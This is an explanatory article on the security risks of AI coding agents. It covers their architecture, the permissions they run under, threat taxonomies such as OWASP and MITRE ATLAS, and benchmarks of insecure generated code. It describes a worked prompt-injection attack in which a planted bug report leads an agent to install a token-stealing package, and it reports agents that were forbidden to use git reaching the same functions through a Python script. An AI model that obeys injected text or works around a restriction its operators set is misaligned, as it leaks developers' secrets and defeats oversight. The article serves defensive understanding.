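# Security risks of AI coding assistants: executable output, system access and place in the software supply chain

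## What a coding assistant does that a chat model does not

An AI coding assistant uses a language model to write or change software for a developer. The simplest assistants finish the line the developer is typing. Coding agents also run commands, install software and call outside services, and some work unsupervised. Well-known products include GitHub Copilot, Cursor, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

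A language model produces only text. In a chat, a faulty command in that text does nothing until a person runs it. A coding agent can save the text to a file, run it as a command, or download and install a package it names, sometimes before anyone has read it. Most of the security problems specific to coding assistants follow from this difference.

Coding assistants began to act as agents only recently. Code editors have completed single words for decades, and from about 2018 tools such as TabNine, and later Copilot, began to suggest whole functions. *Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of agents on the code-hosting site GitHub, dates the first assistant with agentic abilities to 2024 and the wave of products from nearly all the large AI companies to the spring of 2025. Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer (2026) write in *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* that agents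 became useful for real work only in the autumn of 2025.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a developer types "fix this failing test" into a coding agent on a laptop. (A test is a small program that checks whether part of the software behaves as intended.) *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 142 studies, describes an architecture that most such tools share and that this request would pass through. At every step, it matters whose credentials the action uses (the passwords, keys and tokens that prove an identity to a computer) and who could have written the text the model is reading.

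The request goes first to the harness, the program around the model that builds its input, carries out its actions and enforces permissions. The harness adds material the model may need, such as source files, the error message, the bug report and notes from earlier sessions. It also adds any instruction file, a text file in the project, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that the agent reads as standing guidance. All this has to fit into the context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once, so for a large project the harness searches for the relevant parts. It reads the files under the developer's user account.

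The developer writes only a few words of what a coding assistant reads. Colleagues wrote most of the code, and in an open-source project strangers may have written much of it, as well as the bug reports. Instruction files have especially mixed authorship. Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, checked 22,854 popular and active repositories (project folders with their history) on GitHub and found such files in 26.3% of them, and in 59.6% of the 89 most popular. A project's instructions have a median total length of 818 words and nearly always contain rules, often on how to build the software or what to check before declaring a task done. In 17.7% of cases, the recorded change that created them carried the mark of an AI agent. Another 1.6% contain a block that a framework or tool adds automatically, and 3.4% share a paragraph word for word with the files of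 at least two other owners. An agent may therefore treat text from a software vendor, a stranger's project or another model as the project's own guidance.

Next the harness sends the assembled text to the model, usually on the provider's servers and under the developer's subscription or access key. The model receives it as one long sequence of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. The harness marks which text came from the user and which from a file, but these marks are also tokens. Models are trained to follow them and tend to do so, but no separate mechanism forces them to. A programmer can send a database a command and its data through separate channels, so that nothing in the data can run as a command, but a language model has only one channel. The problem is worse in software projects, as Jha and colleagues point out, because their documentation legitimately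 contains instructions, such as installation commands. An agent must follow some of these instructions to be useful, so it can also follow an attacker's. In a prompt injection attack, someone exploits this by putting text where the model will read it and follow it as if it came from the user.

The model now plans steps, such as opening the test file, running the test and looking at the error, but it can't carry them out itself. It writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its inputs (for example, the tool for running shell commands and the command to run), and the harness carries it out. Depending on the settings, the harness may first show a permission prompt, a request that the user approve the action. The command then runs under the developer's account. Vyskočil and colleagues observe that an agent on a personal laptop has the same access as its user, including stored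 secrets and logins. Developers tend to have a lot of access. In *Coding Assistants Threaten the Software Supply Chain*, Gumbley and Ryan warn that a compromised assistant can move from the developer's machine to production systems, which serve customers.

Some tools come from outside the harness, in extensions that give an agent new abilities or instructions. Many of these extensions are MCP servers, programs that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard since November 2024. An MCP server might let the agent search the company's bug tracker, using an access token that the developer granted when connecting the server. The model learns what each tool does from descriptions the server's author wrote, and both these descriptions and the server's replies go into its context. Whoever controls the server can therefore add text to the model's context for as long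 as the connection lasts.

If the error is caused by a missing library, the agent runs an install command, which downloads the library as a package from a registry, a public collection such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python. The library is now a dependency, outside code that the project relies on. Anyone can publish to these registries, and a package that was trustworthy for years can turn malicious in a minor update, a case that Vyskočil and colleagues single out as particularly devious.

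Installing a package can run code. A package may include an installation script, for example to compile a component for the developer's machine. If the package manager's settings allow such scripts, they run with the same access as the install command, which here is the developer's. A malicious package can then copy credentials off the laptop before the project uses the package, and reading the project's code afterwards would not reveal this. Packages also have their own dependencies, so one command may download code from many authors that neither the developer nor the model has checked.

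Once the library is installed, the agent edits the code and runs the tests again. The laptop is now running code the model has just written, along with the new package, under the developer's account. The harness returns the output, including any errors, to the model, which tries again until the tests pass. Vyskočil and colleagues credit this loop with much of the value of agents, since the same model gives better answers when it can see and correct its mistakes. But any code that runs during the test can print a message, which the model will also read. If the agent looks up the error on the web, whoever wrote the pages it finds can put text in front of the model too.

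Finally, the agent opens a pull request, a proposal to merge its changes into the shared version of the project. It uses the developer's GitHub token or the agent service's account. In most projects the pull request starts the build pipeline, the automated system that tests, builds and releases the software. The pipeline runs on another machine, which may hold its own credentials, such as the key for publishing new versions. If a reviewer accepts the change, the fix and the new dependency reach everyone who installs the next release.

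An attacker who planted text at any of these points would not have needed to steal a password. Jha and colleagues use an old computer security term, the confused deputy, for a program that misuses its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who has none. Ordinary access controls are a poor defence here because they check which account is acting, and the authorised account is acting at every step.

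### Executable output, system access and supply-chain position

A chat model asked about the same test would have suggested a fix and perhaps named the missing library, but the developer would have had to make the changes. Three properties account for the difference.

Executable output means that a computer runs what the assistant writes. A shell command runs at once, while a function may run for years inside a product. Even simple line completion produces executable output, and this creates risk without any attacker. For example, a model can write code that does what the developer asked but leaves out a check on who may see the data. The flaw then stays in the program until someone finds it, and that person may be hostile.

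System access means that the assistant acts on the developer's machine and through the developer's accounts. Only agents have much of it. The standard precaution is a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts which files, networks and accounts a program can reach. A sandbox can keep an agent away from the rest of the laptop, but Jha and colleagues note that it may not stop the agent from misusing a remote service for which it holds a valid token. Vyskočil and colleagues give the example of the key an agent needs to reach its model provider. A manipulated agent could send that key to an attacker, so the key has to be hidden from the agent even though the agent depends on it.

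A coding assistant's place in the software supply chain can put people other than the developer at risk. A software supply chain consists of all the code, tools and services that go into a product, and a supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software or services they already trust and install. Coding assistants choose dependencies and edit build files, so their choices affect the product's users, even those who have never heard of the assistant. Assistants are also components that developers install, and an attacker could compromise the model, the harness or the extensions that many assistants have. Gumbley and Ryan therefore advise developers to vet MCP servers and instruction files as carefully as they would vet a library.

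Each property makes the others more dangerous. A malicious instruction in a bug report is harmless if the program reading it cannot act on it. An assistant with system access can follow the instruction and run a command on a laptop, and through a pull request it can add code to software that thousands of people run.

### Six levels of autonomy

How much of this applies depends on how a developer uses the tool. Jha and colleagues define a scale by what the agent may do without permission and what a person still has to approve. They based it partly on the levels engineers use for self-driving cars.

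| Level | What the assistant does | What a person approves | What a flaw can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, autocomplete | Suggests the next words or lines | Every suggestion | The line in question |
| L1, guided generation | Writes fragments of code on request | Whether to copy each fragment | The fragment the developer adopts |
| L2, multi-file editing | Reads the project and proposes edits across it | Each set of changes | The project, once the developer accepts the changes |
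| L3, tool-using agent | Runs commands and tests, installs packages, uses outside tools | Single commands or risky steps, while supervising | The developer's machine, build servers and connected services |
| L4, autonomous agent | Plans, writes, tests and submits changes | The finished result, such as a pull request | Shared infrastructure and production |
| L5, self-directed agent | Starts maintenance and improvement tasks by itself | The policy that governs the agent, and exceptions | Anything the policy allows |

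Jha and colleagues see two turning points, one of them at L3, where the agent begins to execute actions that it could previously only propose. Package hallucination, a model's reference to a package that does not exist, illustrates the change. An attacker may register the invented name. Up to L2, a developer still has to decide to install the package, but from L3 on, the agent may install it unasked.

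The supervisor of an L3 agent can refuse a command before it runs, but the reviewer of an L4 agent sees a pull request after all the commands have run. By then, a malicious install script will already have run, and the pull request may show no trace of it. Flaws can also reach shared systems before anyone has reviewed the agent's work.

The levels describe a way of working, so one product can occupy several of them. The same agent is at L2 when a developer approves each edit and at L4 when it works unattended in the cloud. The line between L3 and L4 may be thin. Vyskočil and colleagues expect most developers to eventually choose "allow all", because approving every step demands constant attention and removes most of the agent's usefulness. They offer no measurement to support this judgement about usability, but it explains why they would rather confine an unsupervised agent than rely on a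 supervised one. A higher level also does not always mean greater risk, since an L4 agent in a sealed sandbox with no valuable credentials can do less damage than an L3 agent on a laptop that stores many keys.

Vendors are building for the upper levels. At its developer conference in October 2026, GitHub showed an application that runs agents on several repositories in parallel, and automations that learn from their results and propose changes for developers to approve (Constantin, 2026, *GitHub Universe*).

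### How widely developers use agents

JetBrains surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers from May to July 2026 for *AI Coding Agents* (2026). It found that 90% used coding agents at work at least weekly and 68% used them daily. Claude Code led with 39%, followed by GitHub Copilot with 21% and Codex with 16%. JetBrains sells such tools, but it weighted the answers to correct for several factors, including respondents' familiarity with its products.

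Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reported lower daily use of AI agents at work, at 37% of all respondents in April 2026, up from 14% in 2025, and 40% of developers. The gap between 40% and 68% probably has several causes, since Stack Overflow asked about agents for any kind of work, polled a different population and did so some months earlier. The survey's headline describes agent use at work as mostly monitored, which would put much of it at L3 or below.

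GitHub activity suggests that people see mainly the outcome of a growing share of work. Agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of pull requests in September 2026, some 110 million, up from 17% in March. These figures come from GitHub's annual report, *Octoverse* (2026), as reported in EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests Started With an Agent's First Draft* (2026). However, a pull request does not show how closely anyone supervised the agent that began it, and GitHub, too, has a commercial interest because it sells a coding agent.

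Independent researchers have looked for traces that agents leave in public projects, such as instruction files and signatures on commits. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*, found them in 71.8% of 12,794 projects created after August 2025, compared with 26.5% of 127,670 older ones. The newer projects are disproportionately about AI agents, so the 71.8% figure overstates how widely agents are used in software generally.

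Missing traces, by contrast, lower the estimates. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) combined several methods across more than 180 million repositories and identified 850,157 changes made with Claude Code. Most adoption studies rely on looking up known bot accounts, which would have found 28,154 of those changes, or 3.3%.

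## Threat models and taxonomies

### The confused deputy

The name "confused deputy" comes from an accident that Hardy (1988) describes in *The Confused Deputy*. It happened at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the operating system gave it permission to write there. Customers could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One customer named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The customer didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records with debugging output.

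The compiler had authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and the company that installed it. Hardy argued that the compiler went wrong because it could not specify which authority to use when it opened a file. Checking for the billing file's name would have left other sensitive files exposed, and banning the whole directory would have blocked legitimate requests. The engineers then let the compiler switch explicitly between its two authorities, but some applications needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a resource and carry the right to use it. A customer would pass the compiler a capability for the output file, and a customer without access to the billing file could not pass one for that file.

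A coding agent is in much the same position as that compiler, because it holds a developer's permissions and reads text from people who have none. Suppose the maintainer of an open-source library asks an agent on a laptop to work through the open bug reports on the project's public issue tracker. One report, posted by a stranger, describes a crash and tells the reader to install a package that the stranger published a day earlier. The agent installs it. The package's installation script runs under the maintainer's account, reads the GitHub access token on the laptop and sends it to the stranger.

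The agent had permission to run programs on that laptop, which the stranger lacked. In one respect the agent is easier to exploit than the compiler, because the stranger's text can influence which action the agent takes. The customer at Tymshare could supply only a file name, and programmers had already decided what the compiler would do with it.

### Five boundaries and twenty-one threats

Jha and colleagues place the confused deputy within a wider threat model, which describes who might attack a system, where they could get in and what they could do. Their search for work published from 2021 to August 2026 returned 1,211 articles. They read 546 abstracts and, after following up citations, selected 142 studies that report an attack, defence, measurement or benchmark. Their taxonomy therefore reflects what researchers have chosen to study.

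The model starts from trust boundaries, the points where one part of a system relies on data or actions from another. Jha and colleagues identify five: between developer and agent, agent and model, agent and tools, local machine and cloud, and agent and the outside ecosystem of packages and extensions. In the invented attack, the stranger's text crosses from the agent to the model in the model's input. The install command crosses from the agent to a tool, and the package comes in from the ecosystem. At any one boundary, the attack would look like an ordinary event, such as a permitted command or a download from a well-known registry. Jha and colleagues stress this point because data that an attacker has corrupted at one boundary tends to be trusted again at the next.

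They also distinguish five kinds of adversary by what each can do:

- An external adversary has no legitimate access and works through text that the agent reads.
- A compromised insider misuses real access, or has lost control of an account.
- A compromised agent acts against the developer's interest.
- A third-party adversary controls a service that the agent uses.
- A supply-chain adversary tampers with the model, its training data, an extension or a package.

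One person can fill several of these roles. The stranger is an external adversary when writing the bug report and a supply-chain adversary when publishing the package. "Adversary" is also a loose term here, because Jha and colleagues count an agent as compromised even if its output is only unreliable.

The threats fall into nine classes. The table's last column gives the worst consequence that Jha and colleagues assign to each threat at L3, the level at which an agent begins to run commands.

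| Class | Threats | Worst consequence at L3 |
|---|---|---|
| Input and context | Prompt injection; poisoning of context and memory | Execution |
| Model and platform | Poisoned training data and backdoors; contamination of shared state; leaks between customers | Repository |
| Code generation | Code that is insecure by default; invented functions and settings | Repository |
| Agentic workflow | Confused deputy and excessive privilege; unsafe execution environments | Execution |
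| Protocols and multiple agents | Compromised extensions; spread from agent to agent | Execution |
| Supply chain | Package hallucination and slopsquatting; subversion of the build pipeline | Execution |
| Infrastructure | Insecure infrastructure and container files; exposure of secrets | Repository for the files, execution for secrets |
| Human-centred | Overtrust; developers who tell the agent to bypass security controls | Execution |
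| Compound | Injection to exfiltration; hallucination to execution; poisoning to deployment; persistence to propagation | Repository for poisoning to deployment, execution for the rest |

The entries are of different types. Prompt injection is an attacker's technique, excessive privilege a weakness, exposure of secrets a consequence and overtrust a human habit. The compound threats are chains built from other entries. The invented attack therefore has several correct labels at once. It begins with prompt injection, makes the agent a confused deputy and ends with an exposed secret, a sequence that closely matches injection to exfiltration. (Exfiltration means sending data out to someone who should not have it.)

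The severity scale has four levels. A flaw is at suggestion level while a person must still accept it. It reaches repository level when it enters the project's code but has not run, execution level when it runs on a developer's machine or a build server, and production level when it affects shared infrastructure or users. At L0 and L1, every threat that applies is rated suggestion level, and at L2 every one is rated repository level. At L4 and L5, according to Jha and colleagues, all twenty-one threats can reach production level.

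The threats' ratings differ only at L3, where fourteen are rated at execution level and seven at repository level. At each of the other levels, all the threats get the same rating, largely because of how the levels are defined. An L2 assistant can only edit the repository, so its errors can't spread further until somebody runs the code. The ratings mainly add the claim that threats that turn text into action become serious one level earlier than threats whose output is code.

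That claim is open to dispute, because an L3 agent usually runs the code it has just written to test it. Vyskočil and colleagues consider malicious generated code more dangerous in agents because an agent may produce and execute it almost simultaneously. Jha and colleagues rate backdoors at repository level until L4, but by their own definition a backdoor that runs during a test on a laptop has reached execution level. The scale also suits leaks poorly, because if a shared platform shows one company's code to another, the harm occurs even at L0, before anyone accepts a suggestion. Jha and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings rest on their own judgement and that others might group some threats differently.

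### The OWASP lists, MITRE ATLAS and CSET's categories

Practitioners have their own classifications. Those of the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, are among the best known. OWASP (2026) credits hundreds of experts with the latest edition of its *Top 10 for LLM Applications*, released in August. The list covers all applications built on large language models (LLMs), including coding assistants. It ranks prompt injection first, followed by the disclosure of sensitive information, excessive agency, supply-chain risks and the poisoning of data or models. The lower half lists, in order, unbounded consumption (uncontrolled use of computing resources), misinformation, the exposure of hidden context (instructions and other material that users are not meant to see), weaknesses in the vectors and embeddings that applications use to look up text, and careless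 handling of a model's output. Excessive agency, which means that a system has more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs, is the closest of these to the confused deputy. It rose from sixth place to third.

The order of risks in the 2026 OWASP LLM Top 10 comes mainly from practitioners' opinions. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a commentary by a security vendor, a vote among practitioners supplied three quarters of the weight and incident data one quarter. The incidents came from public vulnerability databases, which yielded 7,714 cases, 6,639 of them detailed enough to classify. Earlier editions did not check the vote against incident data.

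OWASP keeps a separate list for systems in which the model acts and is more than a component. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, name its ten entries:

1. agent goal hijack
2. tool misuse
3. identity and privilege abuse
4. agentic supply chain vulnerabilities
5. unexpected code execution
6. memory and context poisoning
7. insecure communication between agents
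8. cascading failures
9. exploitation of human trust in agents
10. rogue agents

Most of these describe what goes wrong in an agent, whatever the cause. The list developed from drafts, thousands of comments and review by invited experts. Sotiropoulos and colleagues present it as a response to real events, but they name a specific incident or exploit for only six of its ten entries.

ATLAS, a catalogue from the American research organisation MITRE, lists attackers' tactics (their aims at each stage) and techniques (the ways they achieve those aims). MITRE compiles it from observed attacks and security researchers' demonstrations. GLACIS, a security vendor, counted 16 tactics, 84 techniques and 42 case studies in the February 2026 version. Because techniques are things attackers do, a catalogue of this kind is poorly suited to covering insecure code that a model writes by accident.

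Such accidents come first in an older scheme from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. *Cybersecurity Risks of AI-Generated Code* (Ji, Jun and colleagues, 2024) divides the risks into three categories by where they arise. Models may write insecure code, they may themselves be open to attack and manipulation, and their widespread use may have downstream effects. One such effect is that insecure code models write today may end up in public repositories and then in the training data of future models. The report bases its categories on existing research and adds a small test of five models from early 2024, before coding agents were common.

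### One attack under five schemes

| Scheme | What an entry describes | Labels that fit the invented attack |
|---|---|---|
| Jha and colleagues | A threat to AI-assisted development, from a single flaw to a whole chain | Prompt injection; confused deputy; exposure of secrets; injection to exfiltration |
| OWASP, LLM applications | A risk in an application that contains a model | Prompt injection; excessive agency; supply chain; sensitive information disclosure |
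| Sotiropoulos and colleagues (OWASP, agentic applications) | A way in which an agent fails or causes harm | Agent goal hijack; tool misuse; identity and privilege abuse; agentic supply chain; unexpected code execution |
| MITRE ATLAS | A step in an attacker's operation | LLM prompt injection, followed by other techniques for the later steps |
| Ji and colleagues (CSET) | An origin of risk | Models' vulnerability to attack |

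The five schemes agree most on how the attack begins. All have a category for hostile text that a model obeys, though the agentic list names the result, a hijacked goal, and the others name the method. *LLM Threat Coverage Atlas*, an online guide that matches entries across frameworks, groups ATLAS's prompt injection technique with the first entry of each OWASP list. A small change in the attack's wording can still change its category. Jha and colleagues distinguish prompt injection, which corrupts an agent's instructions, from context poisoning, which corrupts the facts it reasons from and need not contain any instruction. If the stranger's report contains the instruction "install this package", the attack is an injection, but the same theft looks more like poisoning if the report contains only the claim that the library depends on the package.

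The labels for installing the malicious package differ. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* uses an agent that pulls a malicious package from a public source as its example of an agentic supply chain vulnerability. But the installation also fits unexpected code execution, which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises as running unsafe code without proper isolation or review. Jha and colleagues have no separate entry for a malicious package that an attacker names outright. Their closest entry is slopsquatting, which requires the model to invent the name. Ji and colleagues describe injected text that leads a model to write code calling a particular package, but not to install it. Once the installation script starts, the theft is ordinary malware and needs no AI-specific label.

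The label given to an attack matters because it suggests a remedy. A team that files the attack under supply chain will probably vet packages more carefully, whereas one that files it under excessive agency will cut the agent's permissions. Sotiropoulos and colleagues list an exploit involving GitHub's MCP server as a supply-chain problem, while Jha and colleagues treat what appears to be the same demonstration as injection to exfiltration. In that demonstration, a malicious public issue led an agent to copy private material into a public pull request. Jha and colleagues add that every operation was permitted. If so, inspecting the server would not have revealed a fault.

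In *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants*, Maloyan and Namiot (2026) avoid some of this trouble by separately labelling how the hostile text arrives, what form it takes and whether it spreads. The bug report would be labelled as an attack that arrives through the repository, takes the form of text and ends after one use. If the stranger then used the stolen token to plant similar reports in other projects, only the third label would change. Maloyan and Namiot also draw different boundaries from Jha and colleagues. One of their four boundaries separates tools so that one cannot hijack another, and one protects the current session from earlier ones.

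### Whether the risks are new

There is a good case that these are old problems. The principle of least privilege holds that a program should have only the permissions it needs, and a package's installation script does not need the maintainer's GitHub token. Ordinary caution about dependencies would also have stopped the invented attack, since the package was one day old and came from a stranger. Neither precaution requires knowledge of language models. Jha and colleagues describe the weaknesses found in generated code as long-established types, such as database injection and hard-coded passwords. They also point out that developers were switching off certificate checks and copying insecure snippets long before they had AI assistants.

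OWASP also advises developers to assume that the model will eventually follow the wrong instructions, and to limit what it can do and what its output can reach, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. This applies the principle of least privilege to a component that is not expected to become reliable.

The first argument that AI coding assistants pose new security risks is that language models receive instructions and data through the same channel. Maloyan and Namiot attribute prompt injection to this shared channel, and no method yet separates instructions from data in a model as reliably as programmers can in a database.

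This difference also weakens Hardy's solution. The compiler's programmers could write one line that used the company's authority for the statistics and another that used the customer's authority for the debugging output. An agent's next command may derive from both the maintainer's request and the stranger's report, with no line of code to separate them. Jha and colleagues note that fixed permissions cannot distinguish an action the developer wanted from the same action prompted by malicious text. A system could in principle label every piece of data with its origin and check the label before each action, but labels can get lost when models paraphrase and combine what they read. The closest designs track where data came from within a single agent, and researchers have tested them on general tasks, not across the repositories, extensions and build pipelines of a software project.

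Least privilege therefore reduces the damage but does not remove the confusion. An agent that needs to read private code and open public pull requests can leak the code using only the permissions its work requires.

The second argument for novelty, that code now runs as soon as it is generated, is weaker on its own. Build pipelines have long run new code within minutes of its arrival, and package managers have long run installation scripts that nobody read. In both cases, though, a person first decided to submit the code or install the package, and an agent removes that step. The jump in severity that Jha and colleagues describe at L3 reflects the same change.

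Vyskočil and colleagues sort the risks into three groups by age. The old risks are supply-chain attacks, which agents make worse, whether the malicious code is in a dependency or in the assistant's output. The new risks arrived with earlier AI assistants, which could not yet act in the user's environment: mistakes, hallucinations, prompt injection, models that pursue harmful aims of their own, reliance on the vendor, and the loss of human skill. The two "brand new" risks come from the agent's ability to act in that environment. The agent may behave like a virus or backdoor, and it may send out sensitive data.

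The "brand new" group is the least convincing part of this scheme. A program that abuses its user's permissions is a Trojan horse, which Hardy called the companion of the confused deputy problem. Prompt injection, which Vyskočil and colleagues put in the middle group, is more plausibly new. They support their sorting with argument but no measurements. They propose conventional safeguards: a container, a firewall, a separate copy of the repository and a vault for credentials.

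Coding agents forbidden to use the version-control command git have reportedly reached the same functions through a Python script. This behaviour has no obvious counterpart in older software, since a compiler does not look for a way around a restriction. Such workarounds are a problem for lists of forbidden commands, but much less so for isolation, which works whatever command the agent chooses. The harms and the best precautions are mostly familiar, but the route of attack is new and has no complete remedy.

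### Severity without frequency

A company cannot use any of these schemes to estimate how likely the invented attack is. Jha and colleagues rate threats by their worst case, so one that occurs once in a million sessions can receive the same rating as one that occurs every day. They know of no study that measures how often a hallucinated package name leads to code execution under realistic permissions. They also say there is little measurement of how often developers instruct agents to weaken security controls.

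The number of entries doesn't indicate frequency either, because it depends on how finely the authors divide the subject. Jha and colleagues count prompt injection twice, once by itself and once as the first step in a chain. Maloyan and Namiot give the size of their catalogue as 42 attack techniques in one place and 31 in another.

Of the schemes compared here, only the OWASP list for LLM applications formally weights recorded incidents. Ranking by raw incident count would have dropped prompt injection from the top ten and put misinformation near the top, although practitioners had voted misinformation near the bottom. The vote and the incident record largely agreed on excessive agency, which gives some support to the concern about agents' permissions.

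OWASP explains the low count by saying that "teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine. This is plausible, but the incident data cannot confirm it, because the count would also be low if attackers seldom tried the method or victims seldom noticed it. The maintainer in the example might discover that the token was stolen without ever connecting the theft to a bug report. The evidence is not enough to support Invicti's conclusion that low counts mean the defences are working. Public databases also mainly record flaws that somebody reported, many of which no attacker ever used. They do not record how many times agents read hostile text and ignored it, so the counts cannot be used to calculate a success rate for attacks.

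## Benchmarks of the security of generated code

Researchers can measure how often assistants write insecure code without any attacker's involvement, whereas threat taxonomies do not show how often any failure occurs. Under controlled conditions, researchers give assistants a fixed set of programming tasks, called a benchmark, and test the resulting code for security flaws.

### How a benchmark tests for security

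Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) present LSCBench in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*. In one example task, they deleted a component from a Java application and had six coding agents rewrite it from a 322-line specification. The component connects storage drives to a server, and it has to run a system command containing values that users have stored, such as the location of a drive. The specification describes the command in full but contains nothing about security, and the agent can choose how to launch the command.

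The program can connect the drive by passing each stored value to the operating system as a separate item, or by inserting the values into a line of text that a shell interprets. Both methods work, but if the program uses a shell, a user can include a further command in a stored value and the server will run that too. This flaw is called command injection.

After each agent finished, Wu and colleagues ran two sets of tests it had not seen. Twelve functional tests checked whether the component did its job, and all six versions passed. Three security tests attempted the injection. Four versions withstood it, but those from Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi-K3, which used a shell, did not, and a developer trying them out would not have noticed the flaw.

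These security tests are exploits that attack the running program. The alternative is static analysis, in which a tool reads the code without running it and reports patterns that are often dangerous. *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021), an early study of GitHub Copilot, combined static analysis with manual inspection and found about 40% of Copilot's completions in security-relevant situations vulnerable. At the time, Copilot could only complete code. The study also had no functional test, as *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out in a comparison of benchmarks, so the 40% may include code that would not have worked.

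Static analysis takes little effort because the same rules apply to any task, but it misses some flaws and reports others that do not exist. Two analysers can also disagree widely. In *RiskyPy*, Chenail-Larcher, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) checked programs from two small models with the analysers Bandit and Semgrep. Bandit found no flaws in 9.9% of one model's programs and 5.0% of the other's, while Semgrep found none in 32.7% and 34.6%, respectively.

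A successful exploit proves that a program has a flaw, but a failed one doesn't prove that the program is secure, since a different attack might have worked. Exploit tests therefore give an upper bound on security, as von Arx, Mündler and colleagues (2025) explain in *AutoBaxBuilder*. They also take a lot of work, because somebody has to write them for each application. Vero, Mündler and colleagues (2025) did so for *BaxBench*, which combines 28 web applications with 14 programming frameworks to make 392 tasks. Their exploits succeeded against about half of the generated programs that worked correctly.

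Von Arx and colleagues later automated most of this labour. In their system, a language model invents the application and writes its tests and exploits. The system keeps an exploit only if it succeeds against a vulnerable version of a program and fails against a repaired one. A new application costs less than $4, and the human work falls from about three hours to 15 minutes of checking.

Security tests can themselves be faulty. Wu and colleagues took most of their cases from an existing collection and found that many of its tests searched the source text for particular words, so a program could pass by including the right comment. They rewrote the tests, then ran them on vulnerable programs with the text of the real fix pasted in as comments. If such a program passed, they dropped the task.

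### Functional, security and joint pass rates

Suppose a benchmark has *N* tasks and an agent attempts each once. For task *i*, let *F*ᵢ be 1 if the code passes all the functional tests and 0 otherwise, and let *S*ᵢ be the same for the security tests.

- The functional pass rate is the sum of all *F*ᵢ divided by *N*.
- The security pass rate is the sum of all *S*ᵢ divided by *N*.
- The joint pass rate is the sum of all products *F*ᵢ*S*ᵢ divided by *N*, which is the share of tasks with code that both works and is secure.

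LSCBench has 450 tasks. Claude Fable 5, the model with the highest joint rate, produced these results:

| | Passed the security tests | Failed the security tests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the functional tests | 113 | 297 | 410 |
| Failed the functional tests | 1 | 39 | 40 |
| Total | 114 | 336 | 450 |

Its functional pass rate is 410/450 (91.1%), and its joint pass rate is 113/450 (25.1%). Of the 410 working programs, 297 (72%) contained the flaw that the task was designed to detect.

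The security pass rate can be misleading by itself because code that does nothing is usually secure. For example, an upload page that rejects every file will never accept a malicious one. In the table, the security rate (25.3%) is almost the same as the joint rate, but only because Wu and colleagues designed the tests to prevent easy passes. When they ran 762 candidate tasks without filling in the missing code, eight still passed, mostly because a service that could not start could not be attacked. They removed those cases.

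An experiment by Chenail-Larcher and colleagues shows how large the error from measuring security alone can be. They had the two small models review their own code for security problems and rewrite it. The security rate improved because more of the code was free of findings, but the share of programs that worked, as judged by another language model, fell from 57.4% to 14.8% for one model and from 72.3% to 22.8% for the other. The joint rate, using Semgrep as the security test, fell from 19.8% to 7.9% and from 21.8% to 11.9%.

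The names of these rates vary. Wu and colleagues use "SecPass" for the security rate, while Zhao and colleagues use it for the joint rate.

### LSCBench: six agents on 450 tasks

LSCBench starts from 150 vulnerabilities in seven programming languages. 115 come from CVEs, entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, and security experts built the other 35 from flaws in their own companies' Java code. Each vulnerability yields three tasks, in which the agent must fill in the affected functions (a median of 94 lines), rewrite the affected files (480 lines) or rebuild a large part of the project (2,480 lines). The agents worked at their highest reasoning settings, without internet access or anyone to answer questions.

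| Model | Functional pass rate | Joint pass rate | Vulnerable share of working code | Secure in all three versions of a case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | 72% | 12.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 72% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 75% | 8.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 76% | 7.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 76% | 6.7% |
| Kimi-K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% | 82% | 2.0% |

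The ability to write working code was a poor predictor of security here. Kimi-K3 had the highest functional rate and the lowest joint rate. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's joint rate was low mainly because of code that did not work, since its working code was about as secure as GLM-5.3's. Success was also inconsistent (last column). Fable 5 avoided the flaw in all three versions for only 18 of the 150 cases.

Results varied widely by type of weakness. The six agents did best on memory safety, with an overall joint rate of 34.3%. The defence there is often a single check that a careful programmer would include anyway, such as confirming that a list is not empty before reading from it. The agents did worst on information exposure (0.7%) and server-side request forgery (2.4%), in which a user tricks a server into fetching something it should not. One request forgery task came from LocalAI, a program for running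 AI models. GPT-5.6 Sol's version would read any file on the server's disk that a user named. The official fix restricts reading to one folder, which none of the six agents did.

Wu and colleagues conclude that agents produce secure code as a side effect of writing code well, rather than by thinking about how someone might attack it. This fits the pattern, although only 15 of the 150 cases belong to the two worst categories. These failures may also not all be coding errors, since a human programmer with the same specification could have asked which files were off limits.

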